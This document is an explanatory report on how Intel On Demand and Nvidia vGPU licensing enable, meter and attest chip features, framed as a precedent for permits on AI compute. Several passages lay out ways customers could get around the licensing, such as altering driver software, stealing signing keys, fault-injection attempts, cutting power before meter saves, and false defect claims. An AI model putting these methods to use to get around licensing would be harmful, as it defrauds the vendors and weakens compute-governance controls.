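# Intel On Demand and Nvidia vGPU licensing as precedents for licensed AI compute

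## What it means for a chip feature to need a license

A company can own a server processor with working circuits that stay off until the vendor issues a license. A license here is a digitally signed record, usually a small file, that allows the chip or the software driving it to provide a feature. *Enable Intel On Demand*, Lenovo's instructions for server customers, explains that basic capabilities work from the first installation while others "remain inactivated". To turn one on, the customer orders it, gets a code by email, and enters the code and the processor's identification number on a website. The customer then downloads a file, loads it into the processor and power-cycles the server, without needing any new hardware.

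The system behind those instructions was Intel On Demand. Intel unveiled it in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon (SDSi), tried it with some customers on two earlier processor generations, and launched it commercially in January 2023 with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors. According to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023), 36 of the 52 new models supported it, at list prices from $624 to $10,710. Most of the features Intel sold this way were accelerators, blocks of circuitry that do one job faster than the processor's general-purpose cores. They compress and encrypt data, move it between memory and storage, and answer database queries. Intel offered a one-time "activation" model and a pay-per-use "consumption" model, and extended both to the fifth Xeon generation. The program has since ended. Intel archived its public repository of On Demand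 documents on November 10, 2025, as TechSpot reported, and the current Xeon 6 processors do not have the feature.

Nvidia's vGPU licensing, which is still in use, applies to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems train and run on. A vGPU, or virtual GPU, is all or part of a physical Nvidia GPU that software presents to a virtual machine (a simulated computer) as its own. Nvidia sells vGPU licenses for streamed applications (vApps), office desktops (vPC), professional graphics workstations (vWS) and general computation, including AI (vGPU for Compute). The virtual machine borrows its license from a license server. According to Nvidia's *Licensing* guide, if the machine has no license 20 minutes after starting, its compute performance drops "to an idle level" until it gets a valid one. The guide's sample status report shows an H100, a data-center chip that AI companies have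 used heavily, running on a license that expires the next day.

### Why vendors ship features turned off

A modern processor is expensive to design, but each additional copy costs comparatively little to make, so a chipmaker would rather sell one design at several prices than create a new design for each class of buyer. Economists call the cheaper version a damaged good. In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) observed that manufacturers may deliberately damage some of their output to price discriminate, meaning to charge more to the buyers who will pay more. They added that the result can be a Pareto improvement, which leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

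Turning off a feature in some chips can benefit the vendor and every buyer, as these invented figures show. Suppose a processor costs $100 to make. Ten buyers need its accelerator and would pay $1,000 for the full chip, or $500 for one without it. Ten others don't need the accelerator and would pay $400 for either chip. If the vendor sells only one version, it earns the most by charging $1,000 and selling only to the first group, for a profit of $9,000. Selling to all twenty at $400 would bring only $6,000. If the vendor instead turns off the accelerator in some chips and sells those for $390 and the full chip for $880, the first group still prefers the full chip, the second group gets a processor it would have gone without, and profit rises to $10,700. But if the second group had thirty buyers, the first group would be worse off with two versions, because a vendor with one version would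 have charged everyone $400.

Intel sold chips with disabled features long before On Demand. Tredennick (1991) reported in Microprocessor Report that Intel made three products from essentially the same piece of silicon, the 486. The complete 486DX cost $588. The 486SX, with its floating-point unit (the circuit for fast arithmetic on fractional numbers) disabled, cost $258. A 486SX owner who later wanted that arithmetic could buy the 487SX, a full-function 486, for $799. With a license, the owner can enable a disabled feature without buying a second chip. Intel tried this on a desktop processor in 2010, charging $50 to unlock features of the Pentium G6951.

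The savings from On Demand came partly from offering fewer processor models. ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward*, a detailed review of the 2023 processors, noted that Intel could keep to 52 models because it did not need a separate one for each combination of accelerators. Intel's executives emphasized the benefits to customers. Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at the company, told reporters that buyers often do not know on the first day whether their software will use an accelerator, since programmers need time to adapt it, and that they should not have to pay for one in the meantime. Intel officials also said On Demand lowered the upfront cost of the silicon. ServeTheHome saw no discount in the base prices, and if that is right, buyers who never wanted accelerators benefited little.

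Other circuits are off because they are broken. Manufacturing flaws often spoil one part of a chip and leave the rest working, so makers test each chip and sell the imperfect ones as lower grades, a practice known as binning. PhoneArena described Intel doing this with chips from the edge of the silicon wafer, which may run hot or have a dead core. Some designs also include spare units, which leaves room for faulty ones. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* lists 144 processing units in Nvidia's full H100 design, of which 132 are in service in the version for large servers. A license cannot fix a faulty core, so a vendor can license only a feature that passed its tests. The design must also include a switch that still works after the chip has left the factory.

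### The parts of a licensing system

When a program needs a piece of hardware, an operating system such as Windows or Linux uses a driver, software that translates requests into commands the device accepts. The driver is stored on the computer's disk, and whoever administers the computer can replace it. Firmware is also software, but the manufacturer puts it inside the device, where it runs beneath the operating system. An administrator can usually install new firmware only if the manufacturer has approved it.

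To keep a license through a restart, a chip needs non-volatile memory, which retains its contents when the power goes off. Intel's processors stored their licenses in their own small non-volatile memory, so an activated feature stayed active after a restart. By default, an Nvidia virtual machine borrows a license each time it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

Licensing also requires a way to tell chips apart. Intel gives each processor a unique 64-bit identifier, the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN). Lenovo's website produced each activation file for one specified PPIN, so a customer who replaced a defective processor had to request a new file.

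The digital signature is what keeps customers from writing their own licenses. The issuer holds a secret number, the signing key, and publishes a matching public key. In the method that Intel (2022) specifies for reports that its On Demand processors sign, the public key is a point Q on a mathematical curve. The key's owner computes it by adding a fixed, publicly known point G to itself d times, where d is the signing key:

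Q = dG

Computing Q from d is quick, and the method's security depends on how hard it is to compute d from Q. To sign a record m, the issuer computes its hash H(m), a 384-bit fingerprint that changes if even one character of m changes, and combines the hash with d to make the signature s. Anyone who has m, s and Q can use a fixed formula to check whether the signature is valid. The check doesn't require d, so a chip can store the public key openly and still detect a forgery.

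A valid result proves only that someone with the signing key signed exactly this record. It does not prove that the record is recent or that only the vendor had the key. If a thief copies the signing key, the thief's licenses pass the same check as the vendor's.

In attestation, the chip holds a signing key and signs a report about its own identity and state, which an outsider can check. The outsider normally first sends a fresh random number that the chip must include in what it signs, so that nobody can pass off an old report as current. On Demand processors could attest to the contents of two areas of their memory, one recording which licenses the chip held and the other how long it had used each feature.

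A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs several of them on one physical server, and cloud companies rent them out by the hour. A vGPU gives a virtual machine a share of a graphics processor (GPU). The administrator can instead give it a whole GPU, which is called pass-through, or run the operating system directly on the server without virtual machines, which is called bare metal. Nvidia's license rules depend on which of these three setups the customer chooses.

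### Contract, driver or chip

A vendor can put the same license requirement for a feature in a contract, in driver software, or in the chip itself. This choice greatly affects how much effort a customer needs to get around the requirement.

Nvidia uses both of the first two, and its customer guide lists where each applies. The guide doesn't cover whole GPUs used for computing, but the cloud-software company Rafay gives the rule for them.

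| How the customer uses the GPU | License needed | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| vGPU for office desktops | vPC or vWS | Software |
| vGPU for professional graphics | vWS | Software |
| vGPU for streamed applications | vApps, one per simultaneous user | Software for one user, contract for the rest |
| vGPU for Compute | NVIDIA AI Enterprise | Software |
| Whole GPU, professional 3D graphics | vWS | Software |
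| Whole GPU, ordinary PC applications | vApps | Contract only |
| Whole GPU, standard computing | None | Nothing to enforce |

Where only the contract applies, the vendor relies on the customer to count its users and buy enough licenses. Machines do not check out licenses from a server, and Nvidia's status tool reports the product as licensed anyway. A vendor that suspects cheating has to find evidence and then make a legal claim. But contracts can set conditions that a chip could not easily measure. Nvidia's terms limit vApps users to applications and desktops that run in a remote session, and it would be hard to build a circuit that recognized one. The streamed-application row shows how much more a contract can require than software enforces. According to Nvidia's *vGPU FAQ*, the customer needs one license for each simultaneous user, so forty for forty people, but software enforces only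 one.

Software can enforce a license without legal action. Nvidia's driver in the virtual machine contacts the license server, and performance falls if the driver doesn't get a license. The driver also checks the signature on the file that specifies where to find the server. But these checks run in software on a computer that the customer, or the customer's cloud provider, controls. Someone with enough skill and access can try to alter that software, and an alteration that works on one machine can be copied to thousands.

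Intel On Demand checks licenses inside the processor. *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, Intel engineer Box's (2022) description of the Linux driver, explains that the driver forwards each request to the hardware, which authenticates the license and enables the feature. Before passing on a license, the driver checks that the processor supports the scheme and that the file fits into a 1,024-byte mailbox, but it never examines the signature. Any customer could rewrite this open-source code, but would gain nothing because the hardware validates the license against a key record already stored in the processor before changing the configuration (Linux kernel documentation, 2022). To get a feature without paying, a customer would need the signing key or a flaw in the chip's firmware or circuits.

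An unlicensed Xeon lacked only some accelerators and was still a complete server processor. Nvidia's software can slow an unlicensed vGPU on an H100 almost to a standstill, but the same H100 needs no license for standard computing when it isn't divided into virtual GPUs. Neither company has used a check inside the chip to decide whether the chip may compute at all.

Some researchers in AI governance propose a compute permit, a license without which an AI chip would do no computing work, or none above a set amount. In the version known as offline licensing, the chip would need no network connection, but it would stop or slow down unless it held an unused signed permit. Intel and Nvidia built their systems to sell features, and their customers had good reason to want the licenses to work. What do these systems show about requiring a permit to use AI compute?

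## How Intel On Demand unlocked features on a Xeon processor

### The features and the two ways to pay

Intel sold five features through On Demand on its fourth-generation Xeon processors and added a sixth with the fifth generation. Intel's sales page and Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024), a manual for server owners, list them:

- QuickAssist Technology (QAT) compresses and encrypts data, which frees the processor's general-purpose cores for other work.
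- Dynamic Load Balancer (DLB) manages queues of tasks in hardware and passes them to the cores.
- Data Streaming Accelerator (DSA) copies and transforms data on its way between memory, storage and the network.
- In-Memory Analytics Accelerator (IAA) speeds up database queries and reduces the memory they need.
- Software Guard Extensions (SGX) encrypts parts of memory to create enclaves, private regions designed to keep out even the operating system.
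- Virtual RAID on CPU (VROC), the fifth-generation addition, manages several drives as one, usually so that data survives when a drive fails.

Lenovo sold the accelerators in four packages. Communications & Storage Suite 4 contained QuickAssist, the load balancer and the streaming accelerator, while Suite 2 left out the streaming accelerator. Analytics Suite 4 contained the analytics and streaming accelerators, and Analytics Suite 1 had only the analytics one. The numbers in the names probably refer to how many copies of an accelerator the license turned on. According to an Intel support page, the largest of its three fifth-generation designs had up to four copies of each accelerator. The middle design had up to two copies each of QuickAssist and the load balancer, and one each of the other two. The smallest had no circuits for QuickAssist or the load balancer, so a license could not add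 them.

Customers could activate a feature permanently or pay by use, depending on the seller. Of the six providers Intel named, HPE and phoenixNAP, which rents out physical servers, offered only pay-per-use. Supermicro, Variscale and Montage Technology offered only permanent activation, and Lenovo offered both. Intel left much of the contact with customers to these companies. According to Byrne's *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*, an editorial for the research firm TechInsights, a customer who wanted a feature after buying a server had to request it from the server maker or reseller that had supplied the machine.

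### From an order to a working feature

Suppose a company owns a Lenovo server with two Xeon processors and wants to use QuickAssist. If it had ordered the feature with the server, Lenovo or one of its business partners would have activated it during assembly. Buying it later takes several steps.

After the order, Lenovo emails an authorization code that serves as proof of purchase but does not itself unlock features on the processor. For an order of fifty upgrades, Lenovo sends fifty codes by default, which suits a reseller who buys in advance and activates features for one customer at a time. A company upgrading its own servers can ask for one code that works fifty times.

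The company then reads each processor's identifier, the PPIN. It can do this through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to monitor and configure the machine. Lenovo requires all processors in a server to have the same On Demand features, so the company needs two licenses for a two-processor server.

On Lenovo's website, the company enters the authorization code, the server's model and serial number, and the processor's PPIN. The website then generates a file for that processor. Lenovo calls the file an activation key, although it is a license and the signing key stays with the issuer. The company uploads the file through the management controller. If it has bought several files over time, it must install them in the order it acquired them, though the manual does not explain why. Lenovo keeps a record of the files generated for each processor,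 so an owner who loses one can download it again.

The processor needs two records to enable licensed features. The authentication key certificate (AKC) identifies the key that may sign the processor's licenses. The capability activation payload (CAP) is the signed license, which specifies the features to enable. According to Box, software first writes the AKC to the processor's memory and then sends the CAP, which the hardware checks against the AKC.

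Lenovo's customers load only one file, and the manual never mentions an AKC. The AKC is probably already in the processor when the server ships, though the file might contain both records. Intel's format for reporting a processor's licenses has a separate code for a chip that holds a key record but no licenses yet. A new server would be in this state before its first activation if the AKC were installed before shipping.

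QuickAssist still does not work until the server is power cycled, as both Box and Lenovo state. Restarting only the operating system is not enough. Lenovo's controller displays a reminder when it accepts the file, and Lenovo's status report for each processor includes a count of pending activation payloads, presumably licenses waiting for the next power cycle. Neither company explains the requirement, but a plausible reason is that the processor configures its circuits, and the operating system looks for new devices, only during startup. A few minutes out of service is a minor inconvenience for a feature that the customer buys once, but it would be a much larger one if the license had to be replaced every week.

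### What a license contains

Intel published the layout of a license as the processor stores it:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 4 bytes | 1 for a one-time upgrade, 2 for a metered one |
| License ID | 8 bytes | A 64-bit number for tracking the license |
| PPIN | 8 bytes | The identifier of the processor |
| Reserved | 8 bytes | No documented use |
| Revision | 4 bytes | A revision number for the license |
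| Bundle count | 4 bytes | The number of feature bundles that follow |
| Feature bundle (repeats) | 32 bytes each | A 4-byte code for the features, then 28 reserved bytes |

A license with n feature bundles therefore takes up

36 + 32n bytes

or 68 bytes for one bundle and 132 for three. The file that the customer loads has to be larger, since it also carries the signature. A processor can hold several licenses, and next to the size of each it stores one bit that marks the license as valid. In the source code of its Linux tool for loading licenses, Intel (2022) defines a maximum of 16 per processor.

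The code for a bundle has only four characters, such as CC02, so a license contains no detailed instructions for configuring the chip. The processor must already have the settings for each code. Chipmakers commonly set a processor's permanent options at the factory by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon. Intel calls each code a "fuse bundle", so an On Demand license probably changes the settings that a group of such fuses would otherwise fix.

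None of the documented fields holds a date, so a license in this format does not expire, even if the customer is paying by use. Each bundle has 28 bytes that the signature covers and the firmware ignores. The documentation gives no purpose for this space, but Intel may have wanted room to add conditions later, such as an expiry date or a usage limit. Intel would have had to change the firmware to enforce them.

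### Tying a license to one processor

Each license contains the PPIN of one processor, so a customer with a thousand processors cannot buy one activation file and use it on all of them. The other 999 would reject the file, with an error that Lenovo's manual lists as "Invalid processor PPIN in Activation key". Replacing the PPIN in the file with another does not help, because the signature would no longer match the license.

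The license identifies a chip and has no field for the owner, the country or the purpose of the work. It is stored in the processor's memory, so a company that sells a used Xeon presumably sells the activated features with it, and the buyer can install the chip in a different server without asking anyone.

Intel made some provision for moving a license to a replacement processor if the original fails. It says the license ID is used to track a license and "can potentially migrate from one CPU to another". It does not explain how, but the issuer would have to sign a new license for the new PPIN. The eight reserved bytes after the PPIN were probably meant to help, because Intel labels them "Previous PPIN" in the code of its Linux tool. The new license could then keep the old ID and record which processor it came from.

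Lenovo's replacement procedure is consistent with this reading. Before removing the defective processor, the owner reads its PPIN, then enters the number on Lenovo's website and selects the features to transfer. After the owner adds the new processor's PPIN, the website generates a new activation key. None of these steps deletes the license from the old processor. An owner who falsely reported a defect could apparently end up with the feature on two chips, unless Lenovo asked for the old processor back or otherwise caught the fraud.

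### Who signed the licenses

Intel's documentation suggests that it let server makers sign licenses, rather than signing every license itself with a single key and building the matching public key into every processor. Intel describes the key record that a processor stores as a 384-bit hash of "the OEM's ECDSA384 key". An OEM (original equipment manufacturer) here is a server maker such as Lenovo. ECDSA-384 is the signature method from the previous section, in which each signing key d has a matching public key Q.

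The processor stores only a hash of the public key, so it has to get the full key from somewhere before it can check a signature. Intel's wording indicates that the key arrives together with the license. Intel does not spell out the check, but these pieces fit together in one obvious way. The processor has a stored hash h, and it receives a license m, a signature s and a public key Q. It accepts the license only if all of these conditions hold:

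H(Q) = h

s is a valid signature on m under Q

the PPIN in m is the processor's own PPIN

A forger can create a new pair of keys, sign a license and put the new public key in the file. The signature would be valid, but the hash of the forger's public key would differ from h. If the forger puts in the server maker's public key instead, the hash matches, but the signature fails because the forger doesn't have the server maker's signing key. Storing a hash rather than the key also saves scarce memory, because the public key is a point with two 384-bit coordinates, which take up 96 bytes, and the hash takes up 48.

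The license check would be useless if customers could replace h with the hash of their own key, so the processor must also authenticate the AKC. It evidently does, because it counts failed AKCs separately from failed licenses. Intel does not document who signs the AKC, but it is probably Intel, because the processor needs a built-in public key to check the first AKC, and Intel makes the processor. If so, Intel approves a server maker's key, and the server maker uses that key to sign licenses for individual processors.

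It is less clear who physically held those keys. Lenovo's website generates the activation files, so Lenovo may have signed them itself. But the website could also have forwarded each request to Intel, which could have kept a separate signing key for each server maker on its own computers. The published format allows either arrangement, so a company other than Intel could issue licenses that an Intel processor would accept.

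If server makers held the keys, they could sell an upgrade without waiting for Intel to approve it. If each company had its own key, a theft would also do less damage. Someone who stole Lenovo's signing key could write licenses for processors with Lenovo's key record, but processors with Supermicro's record would reject them. The key that signs AKCs would be far more valuable to a thief, who could use it to approve new signing keys.

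Intel would have had to trust its partners to report what they sold. The license format has no field that limits how many licenses a server maker can sign, though Intel may have imposed limits through contracts or through the AKC, whose contents Intel does not describe. Customers' status reports, which show a processor's current licenses, could have revealed some discrepancies. Lenovo invited owners to upload one after each activation but marked the step as optional.

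### What the Linux driver does

An administrator can also load a license from the operating system. Intel wrote a driver for this, which became part of Linux in version 5.18. Version 6.2 added support for reading the usage records behind the pay-per-use model, according to Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features*. Intel also supplied a command-line tool as sample code. When the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked whether that code was "real", Box (2021) replied on the developers' mailing list that it could load real certificates on a production system.

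The driver presents the processor's licensing functions as files. An administrator, or the tool acting for them, writes the AKC to the file provision_akc and the CAP to provision_cap. The driver then copies the record into the processor's mailbox, a 1,024-byte area through which software and firmware exchange messages. The last 8 bytes of the message hold a command, 4 for an AKC or 8 for a CAP, which leaves at most 1,016 bytes for the record. The driver waits for the firmware to report success, a timeout or a failure, and converts the result to a standard Linux error code. The administrator can read the processor's current licenses from another file.

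Box's driver also rejects requests while the management controller is using the mailbox. Like the driver's checks on processor support and file size, this check only blocks messages that the driver could not deliver, and the processor determines whether a license is valid.

A customer can activate a feature without the driver. Lenovo's instructions use the management controller. Because the license is stored in the processor's memory, uninstalling the driver after activation should leave the feature on.

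### Limits on attempts, memory wear and the BIOS lock

The processor limits attempts to load a record. Intel documents separate limits on failed AKCs, failed licenses and the total number of loading operations between power cycles. It does not give the values, but each limit occupies three bits, so none can exceed seven. Intel's Linux tool reads the counters before it sends anything. If failures have reached the limit, the tool stops and displays an instruction to power-cycle the system.

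An administrator could easily remove that check from the tool, but the processor probably enforces the limits as well. Intel describes one of the counters as the number of operations left before the processor requires a power cycle. Lenovo's controller, which does not use the Linux tool, has the error message "Cold reset needed before next provisioning" for what appears to be the same situation.

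Intel does not say why it set these limits. They are more useful against attackers who look for a mistake in the firmware by sending it thousands of malformed files, or who disturb the chip's power supply during the signature check in the hope that it skips a step, than against those who guess signatures at random. The first two attacks often need many attempts, and if a power cycle takes five minutes and allows seven attempts, an attacker gets only about 2,000 a day. Random guessing would be hopeless even at a billion attempts a second, because each guess has a chance of roughly 1 in 2^384 of producing a valid signature. Intel may also have wanted to protect the memory from a faulty program that keeps writing to it.

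That non-volatile memory tolerates a finite number of writes. The processor sets warning flags when it has used 50, 75 and 90 percent of its allowed updates, but Intel does not publish the total. Space can also run out, since the processor's count of licenses only increases. Lenovo lists an error message for a processor without enough room for another license, and its only suggested remedy is to contact support. Owners who bought one or two upgrades would rarely have come near these limits. If a chip had to store a new license every day, its designers would need to know how many writes the memory could survive.

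On newer versions of the hardware interface, the server's BIOS, the firmware that runs before the operating system loads, can also block the operating system from loading licenses. *Add in-band BIOS lock support* (Sathyanarayanan, 2024) updated the Linux driver to respect this lock. While the lock is on, software in the operating system can read the processor's licenses but cannot add a license or a key record. Intel describes the lock as applying to "in-band" access, meaning access from the operating system, so the management controller's separate "out-of-band" route presumably stays open. The lock would make sense for a company like phoenixNAP, whose customers run their own operating systems on rented servers. Without it, a customer with full control of the operating system could use up the processor's limited writes, leaving the company with a worn-out chip when the rental ended.

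## How Intel On Demand measured use, proved its state and handled withdrawal

### The meter certificate

A seller who charges by use needs a record that the customer cannot easily change. On Demand processors kept this record in their own non-volatile memory and, on request, gave software a copy, which Intel calls a meter certificate. The certificate contains the processor's identifier (the PPIN), a master counter, and one counter for each feature bundle, labeled with the same kind of four-character code that appears in licenses.

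The master counter measures how long the processor has had power, and it only goes up. By default, all the counters use units of 1,000 milliseconds, or one second. Each counter has four bytes, so it can reach about 4.3 billion, which takes 136 years at one unit per second. At one unit per millisecond it would take only 50 days, which may be why Intel chose a coarser default.

One certificate gives only running totals, so a seller needs two of them to work out a bill. The share of powered-on time for which the processor counted a feature is

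share = increase in the feature's counter / increase in the master counter

Suppose a server runs without interruption for 30 days. The master counter rises by 30 × 86,400 = 2,592,000 units. If QuickAssist's counter rises by 648,000 units over the same period, the share is

648,000 / 2,592,000 = 0.25

The processor counted QuickAssist for a quarter of the time, or 180 hours. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents an hour, the customer would owe $18. If the server had been off for ten of the thirty days, the master counter would have risen by only 1,728,000. The certificate contains no date, so the seller has to record when it took each reading. It can then compare the master counter with the calendar to work out how long the server was off, but not on which days.

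Running totals make it hard to hide use by skipping a report. A customer who sends nothing in February gains little, because the March certificate includes February's use. Sending January's certificate again would not work either, because the master counter would not have increased. To avoid the charge, the customer would have to stop reporting permanently.

A customer could also try editing the copy. Despite its name, the meter certificate has no field for a digital signature in Intel's published layout. The first four bytes, which Intel calls a "signature", are the letters MTDB, a label for the type of data that follows. To guard against forged readings, a seller needs attestation, in which the chip signs a hash of the meter data.

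Intel lists a "metering update period" setting for newer versions of the hardware interface but doesn't explain it. The setting is probably how often the processor saves its running counts to non-volatile memory. That memory tolerates only a limited number of writes, and saving every second for five years would take about 158 million. If this reading is right, a power cut could erase the record of use since the last save. A customer could avoid having use recorded by cutting the power just before each save, though few customers would run a working server that way.

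### Time enabled or time in use?

Intel's public documents do not make clear whether the counter measures the time a feature is switched on or the time it is busy. In the example, QuickAssist might have been on for 180 hours and idle for most of them, or on all month and busy for 180 hours.

The Linux kernel documentation says the meter certificate contains "utilization metrics" of the enabled features. *platform/x86/intel/sdsi* (Box, 2022), a note that accompanied the code for reading the certificate, used the same phrase and connected it to the pay-per-use model. "Utilization" normally refers to activity, which would suggest that the meter counts time in use. But Intel's layout for the certificate mentions only "the feature being counted" and its "counter data".

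Other evidence suggests that Intel measured how long a feature was enabled rather than how long it was busy. According to ServeTheHome's (2023) explanation of the program, pay-per-use customers could have features "turned on and off when needed" and would pay according to usage. If idle time were free, turning a feature off would not lower the bill. One-second units are also better suited to measuring enabled time, because an accelerator can finish a small job in far less than a second. Some processors also have four copies of an accelerator, so a counter of busy time would need a rule for when only one is working, and Intel gives none. A seller and a customer would still have needed a contract that specified enabled time.

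On either reading, the counter measures time, not how many bytes QuickAssist compressed or how many queries the analytics accelerator processed. If it measures time enabled, a company that compresses one gigabyte in an hour pays as much as one that compresses a thousand.

### The state certificate

The processor's second report, the state certificate, contains the number of licenses the processor holds, the size and valid bit of each, the hash of the key authorized to sign them, and then the licenses themselves. For a processor with two licenses, each for one bundle, the certificate would be about 220 bytes.

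Lenovo's management controller puts this certificate into a larger file, the State Report, which also has a timestamp. The timestamp is outside the part that comes from the processor, so it probably depends on the controller's clock. The sample report in Lenovo's manual has no field for a meter certificate, so pay-per-use readings must have reached the seller some other way.

The published layout of the state certificate, like that of the meter certificate, has no signature over the whole report, so an administrator could add or delete a license in the copy before sending it.

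### How the processor proved its reports

On Demand processors that supported attestation followed the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for checking the identity and state of a computer's components. The party that asks is the requester. The exchange has four steps:

1. The requester and the processor agree on a version of the protocol and on methods for hashing and signing. On Demand supported one of each, SHA-384 and ECDSA-384.
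2. The processor sends a certificate chain, a series of signed records that connects its own public key to a key the requester already trusts.
3. The requester sends a challenge containing a fresh random number, or nonce. The processor signs an answer that covers the nonce.
4. The requester asks for measurements. The processor returns one hash of the memory region that holds the state certificate and another of the region that holds the meter certificate. It signs them if the requester asks for a signature.

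Leaving out some details of the protocol, the signed measurements contain

h₀ = H(license memory)

h₁ = H(meter memory)

s = signature on (nonce, h₀, h₁)

A hash does not reveal the data behind it, so the requester also needs copies of the two certificates, which it can hash and compare with h₀ and h₁. If a customer had changed 648,000 to 64,800 in the meter certificate, its hash would not match h₁. The check could also fail without tampering if the processor updated its counters after software read the certificate but before the measurement. The requester would then have to read both again.

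The seller's computer can exchange messages with the processor only through software on the customer's server, and the seller has no reason to trust that software. This problem came up when Box proposed a Linux interface for On Demand attestation in June 2024, about a year and a half after the commercial launch. Lukas Wunner, who was building general SPDM support into the Linux kernel, recalled that an Intel team had refused to use it for On Demand. Box confirmed that the main reason was that programs outside the kernel could not recheck the signatures themselves.

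The objection makes sense for a seller. If the customer's kernel checks the signature and reports only that it is valid, the customer can rewrite the kernel to report that every time. Wunner had since changed the design to release each signature with everything needed to check it, and to let software choose the nonce instead of relying on the kernel to pick a fresh one. Box answered that the change would come too late for the team's schedule. Box's own driver passed SPDM messages to the processor and returned the replies, so a remote seller could choose the nonce and check the signature on its own computer. The customer's server could block or delay the messages but could not forge a reply.

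### What a remote party learns

After a successful exchange, the seller knows that the processor is a genuine On Demand part. It also knows which licenses the processor holds, how long it has had power, and how much time it has counted for each feature. Box says the exchange is meant to verify that the hardware is authentic and that the report of its configuration is intact.

The seller does not learn which program is running or what data it processes. A bank encrypting its customers' records and a criminal encrypting stolen files could produce identical certificates. The certificates have no field for the processor's location, its owner or the other machines it works with. A customer with a thousand processors could attest to only 900, and the seller would need its own sales records to notice.

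Intel calls the two attestation hashes "firmware measurements", but they cover the license and meter data, not the firmware's code. If an attacker found a flaw that allowed altered firmware to run, that firmware might write false counts to memory and then hash them correctly. To rule this out, a seller would need a measurement of the code itself, from a part of the chip that the attacker had not compromised.

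A customer could refuse to report at all. The license format has no condition that turns a feature off when reports stop, so the seller would have to rely on its contract.

### Could a seller take a license back?

If a pay-per-use customer stops paying, none of the four commands that Intel documents for loading and reading records can revoke the license. The command that carries attestation messages can't revoke it either, and the Linux driver has no file through which an administrator could remove it.

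The processor's count of licenses only rises, so the processor probably never deletes an entry. A license may still stop being in force while its entry remains on the list.

The processor might disable a license without deleting it by changing the valid bit next to it from 1 to 0. Intel does not say what changes the bit. The firmware might clear it when the seller revokes the license or when the owner moves the license to another processor. The bit might instead only record whether the license passed its signature check.

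The statement that pay-per-use features could be turned off as well as on is better evidence that activation was reversible. A seller might have turned a feature off with a new signed license that overrode the old one, or with a command that Intel did not publish. The license might also have stayed valid while ordinary software on the server stopped using the accelerator. The public record therefore shows only that Intel documented no way to revoke a license, not that revocation was impossible.

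Even if Intel On Demand had included a revocation command, a customer who wanted to keep a feature could have refused to load it. Unlike Nvidia's driver, an On Demand processor does not contact a license server, so the seller would have had to rely on the customer to load the command onto the chip.

Expiry would avoid this problem, because the license would end unless the customer got a new one. The processor already had a counter that could have timed it. A license could have specified a limit L, with firmware that turned the feature off once

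master counter ≥ L

The documented license format has no field for such a limit. The limit would also count only the time the server was powered on, so a 30-day license would last 60 days on a server that was off half the time. Expiry on a calendar date would require a clock that the customer could not set back.

### Non-payment, transfer and resale

Lenovo's instructions contain no sign of expiry or revocation either. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQs* lists ten messages that an owner may see when installing a license, and none is about an expired or revoked license. The list is weak evidence about licenses already in place, since it covers only installation. But the contents pages and index of Lenovo's manual also have no entry for expiry, revocation, non-payment or resale.

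Lenovo can cancel authorization codes because it keeps them in its own database. For example, when a reseller splits a code for fifty upgrades into fifty single codes, the original stops working. Once the customer has turned a code into a license and loaded it, canceling the code would not change the processor. Removing a customer number from Lenovo's website does not delete that customer's authorization codes or activation keys.

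For a one-time activation, the seller can withhold the code until the customer pays. Pay-per-use is riskier for the seller because the customer uses the feature before paying. If the customer doesn't pay, a company that rents out whole servers, such as phoenixNAP, can end the rental and take back the machine along with its licenses. A seller whose customer owned the server would have had to send a bill and, if necessary, sue.

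Lenovo makes the customer responsible for reinstalling licenses after a repair, but admits that customers often do not know they have any. Its remote support staff therefore work with the customer and the technician to restore the licenses. A contract could forbid an owner from reselling a processor with its activated features, but the processor could not detect the sale.

### After Intel ended the program

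Intel archived its public On Demand repository in November 2025 and removed many pages about the product from its website. Archiving a repository makes it read-only and sends nothing to any processor. TechSpot noted that others could still copy and develop the code. Neither the TechSpot article nor Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that installed licenses had stopped working or explained what happened to pay-per-use customers.

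Permanent activations should have survived the end of the program. Each license is stored in the processor's own memory, has no documented expiry date and does not depend on an Intel server.

Owners are at greater risk when a processor fails, because the replacement needs a newly signed license, which they cannot get if the issuer has closed its service. Lenovo still had its transfer instructions online in June 2026, which suggests it was still issuing replacement licenses, although the page may have been out of date.

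The position of pay-per-use customers is less clear. Their licenses have no documented expiry date either, and their processors would keep counting even if nobody collected the readings. A seller that wanted to stop metering could have left the feature on for free, sold the customer a permanent license or taken back a rented server. Its contract with the customer would have determined what it was allowed to do.

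## How Nvidia issues and renews vGPU licenses

A virtual machine with an Nvidia vGPU usually borrows its license for one day at a time and has to keep renewing it, whereas an Intel On Demand license stayed in the processor and had no documented expiry date. The Nvidia License System, which reached release 4.0 in October 2026, issues and renews the vGPU licenses. It replaced an older license server that Nvidia retired in 2023, and according to Nvidia's *License Server Overview* it also serves AI Enterprise and Omniverse, the company's 3D simulation software.

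### Which uses need a license

Nvidia still lists its three graphics licenses, vPC, vWS and vApps, in its 2026 release, vGPU 20. A fourth product, vGPU for Compute, comes with a subscription to Nvidia AI Enterprise and lets a data center divide an H100 among several virtual machines that train or run AI models. Nvidia called this product Virtual Compute Server in its guide to vGPU 13, and the driver's settings file uses the same number, 4, for both names.

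The driver selects a vGPU's license type based on the type of vGPU, so an administrator cannot license a workstation as an office desktop to save money. A machine with several workstation vGPUs needs only one license.

A company that trains AI models on whole H100s, using either bare metal or pass-through, needs no vGPU license under the rule Rafay gives for standard computing. Large training runs normally use whole GPUs, since a job that needs thousands of them gains nothing from dividing one.

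A table in Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for vGPU 16 limits the vWS license requirement for bare-metal deployments to workstations and professional 3D graphics. One sentence in the guide omits that limit and gives the license as a requirement for any physical GPU in a bare-metal deployment.

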